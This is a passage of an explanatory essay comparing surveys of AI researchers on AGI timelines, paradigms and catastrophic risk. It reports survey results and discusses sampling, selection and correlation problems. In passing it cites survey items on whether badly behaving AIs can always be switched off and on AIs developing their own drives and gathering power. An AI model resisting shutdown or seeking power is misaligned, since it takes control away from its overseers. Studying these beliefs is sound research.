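*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) came closer to covering all three answers. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a major machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for four of them.

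| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

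The safety researchers were more inclined than the others to believe that present methods would be enough, that AGI was near enough to worry about, and that the danger was real. This is the combination outsiders expect of them. But all nine of their average ratings are multiples of one-seventh, so they seem to be averages of just seven people's answers. Field found most of the safety researchers through one fellowship programme, which also funded his study.

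Across his whole sample, however, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while only 27% agreed that existing paradigms can produce AGI. So at least half must have thought researchers should be concerned without agreeing that existing paradigms can produce AGI.

Field also compared each person's answers and found two clusters of beliefs. People in one cluster see AI as a tool they can switch off and think the risks are overstated. People in the other see advanced AI as an agent that will develop drives of its own and think researchers should worry about catastrophe. He based these clusters on the five statements with the strongest correlations, which did not include the one about paradigms. Views about control seem to have gone together more closely than views about how people will build AGI.

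His data provide much less evidence about when people expect AGI. He asked when people *should* build it, with answers from "never" to "as fast as possible". This preference correlated strongly with how seriously they took the risk, as one would expect, since people who think AGI is dangerous usually want to wait. But someone can expect AGI by 2030 and want it never to arrive. The statement that AGI is too far away to worry about also mixes a date with a judgement about priorities. Someone might expect AGI in 2060 and still think it urgent to prepare.

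In October 2026, a survey by the news site Cybernews asked when respondents expected AGI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian report on the survey, gives the answers of 103 researchers. On a fairly undemanding definition of AGI, 22.3% said it already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% in three to five. 52.4% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods were enough, and 26.2% thought they might be.

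Playtech reports each question separately, but the totals limit how the answers can combine. The percentages correspond to 23 people who thought AGI existed, 45 who expected it within five years and 35 who gave neither answer. On a separate question, 54 thought AGI needed a breakthrough. If nobody who thought AGI existed also thought it needed a breakthrough, then at least 19 of the 45 who expected it within five years must have thought so, even if all 35 in the last group did too. Some respondents therefore shared Byrnes's view that AGI could be near and still need a new idea. The survey is small, and the researchers who answered may not be typical.

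Among the researchers, 30.4% also found it very plausible, and 33.3% somewhat plausible, that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Without the individual answers, nobody can tell whether the people expecting a breakthrough were more or less worried than the rest.

### What even a full cross-tabulation would leave open

Some large surveys cover only risk. In one by MIT researchers, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of danger from AI and judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026). The table lists what each of the main surveys measured.

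| Survey | Answers reported | Did anyone compare each person's answers? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016–2024 | Date, risk | Only Heninger, roughly, for 2022 |
| Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023 | Powerful AI by 2100, risk, short-term questions | Yes, as risk given each short-term answer |
| Field, 2025 | Paradigm, control, concern about risk, desired date | Yes, but without an expected date |
| Murphy and colleagues' panel, 2026 | Date, risk | Only as risk given slow or rapid progress |
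| Cybernews, 2026 | Date, paradigm, risk | No |
| MIT, 2025 | Risk | No |

No published survey appears to have recorded the same person's expected date, paradigm and alignment difficulty together. The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) could come close, because experts also said which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100, with 2050 as the median year if that happened. Comparisons between panellists should use each person's whole range of dates rather than a single best guess, because about half of the variation across all the panel's questions came from individuals' own uncertainty and half from disagreement between them.

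A correlation would not show which belief came first. Field found that people who knew the term "instrumental convergence", for the idea that almost any goal gives an AI reasons to gather power, were less likely to call the risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. He suggested that some scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments, but people who are already worried are also more likely to read about them. Field also ran an experiment in which each participant read a randomly chosen passage. He found no clear difference between the passages' effects, though a few minutes of reading can't show the effect of years in the field.

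Selection can also create a pairing. If people join AI safety only when they both expect AGI soon and think alignment is hard, a survey of safety researchers will find the two beliefs together even if they are unrelated among AI researchers in general. The choice of people can also affect the size of risk estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave an average risk estimate of 50.5% before the event, about three times the average among AI researchers in 2023, though the wording, format and date of the question also differed.

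AI Impacts, by contrast, probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less at the conferences from which it draws its sample. The nonprofit Palisade Research filmed interviews with 22 current or former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, but these don't make up for this, because it found the interviewees through its own contacts. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that safety teams were over-represented and that the people who agreed to take part were mostly those with something to say.

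Respondents may also have taken their views from each other. If a hundred people get their date from the same forecaster, the survey records one opinion a hundred times. In the 2023 study, one of the most informative questions for each camp was whether its own peers would change their minds about the risk. Rosenberg and colleagues thought the more likely reason was that people expected their peers to be responding to new evidence, rather than that they simply deferred to them. The MIT researchers kept the ratings anonymous to reduce pressure to conform, but the experts saw one another's reasoning between rounds and could revise their answers, so their final ratings were not independent.

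Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, sorted the people in one forecasting survey by whether they expected very capable AI by 2030. Its report *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the two groups predicted AI's progress in 2025 about equally well. Neither group has therefore yet earned extra trust on alignment through better short-term forecasts.

To see whether one belief changes with another, researchers have to question the same people more than once. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters in 2025, and again nine months later, to rate AI's likely importance in 2040 on a ten-point scale. The experts' average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06, but about a quarter of all participants changed their rating by more than a point, 15% upward and 11% downward. Because the institute did not repeat a question about alignment, the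 results don't show whether people who change their dates also change their minds about how hard alignment is.
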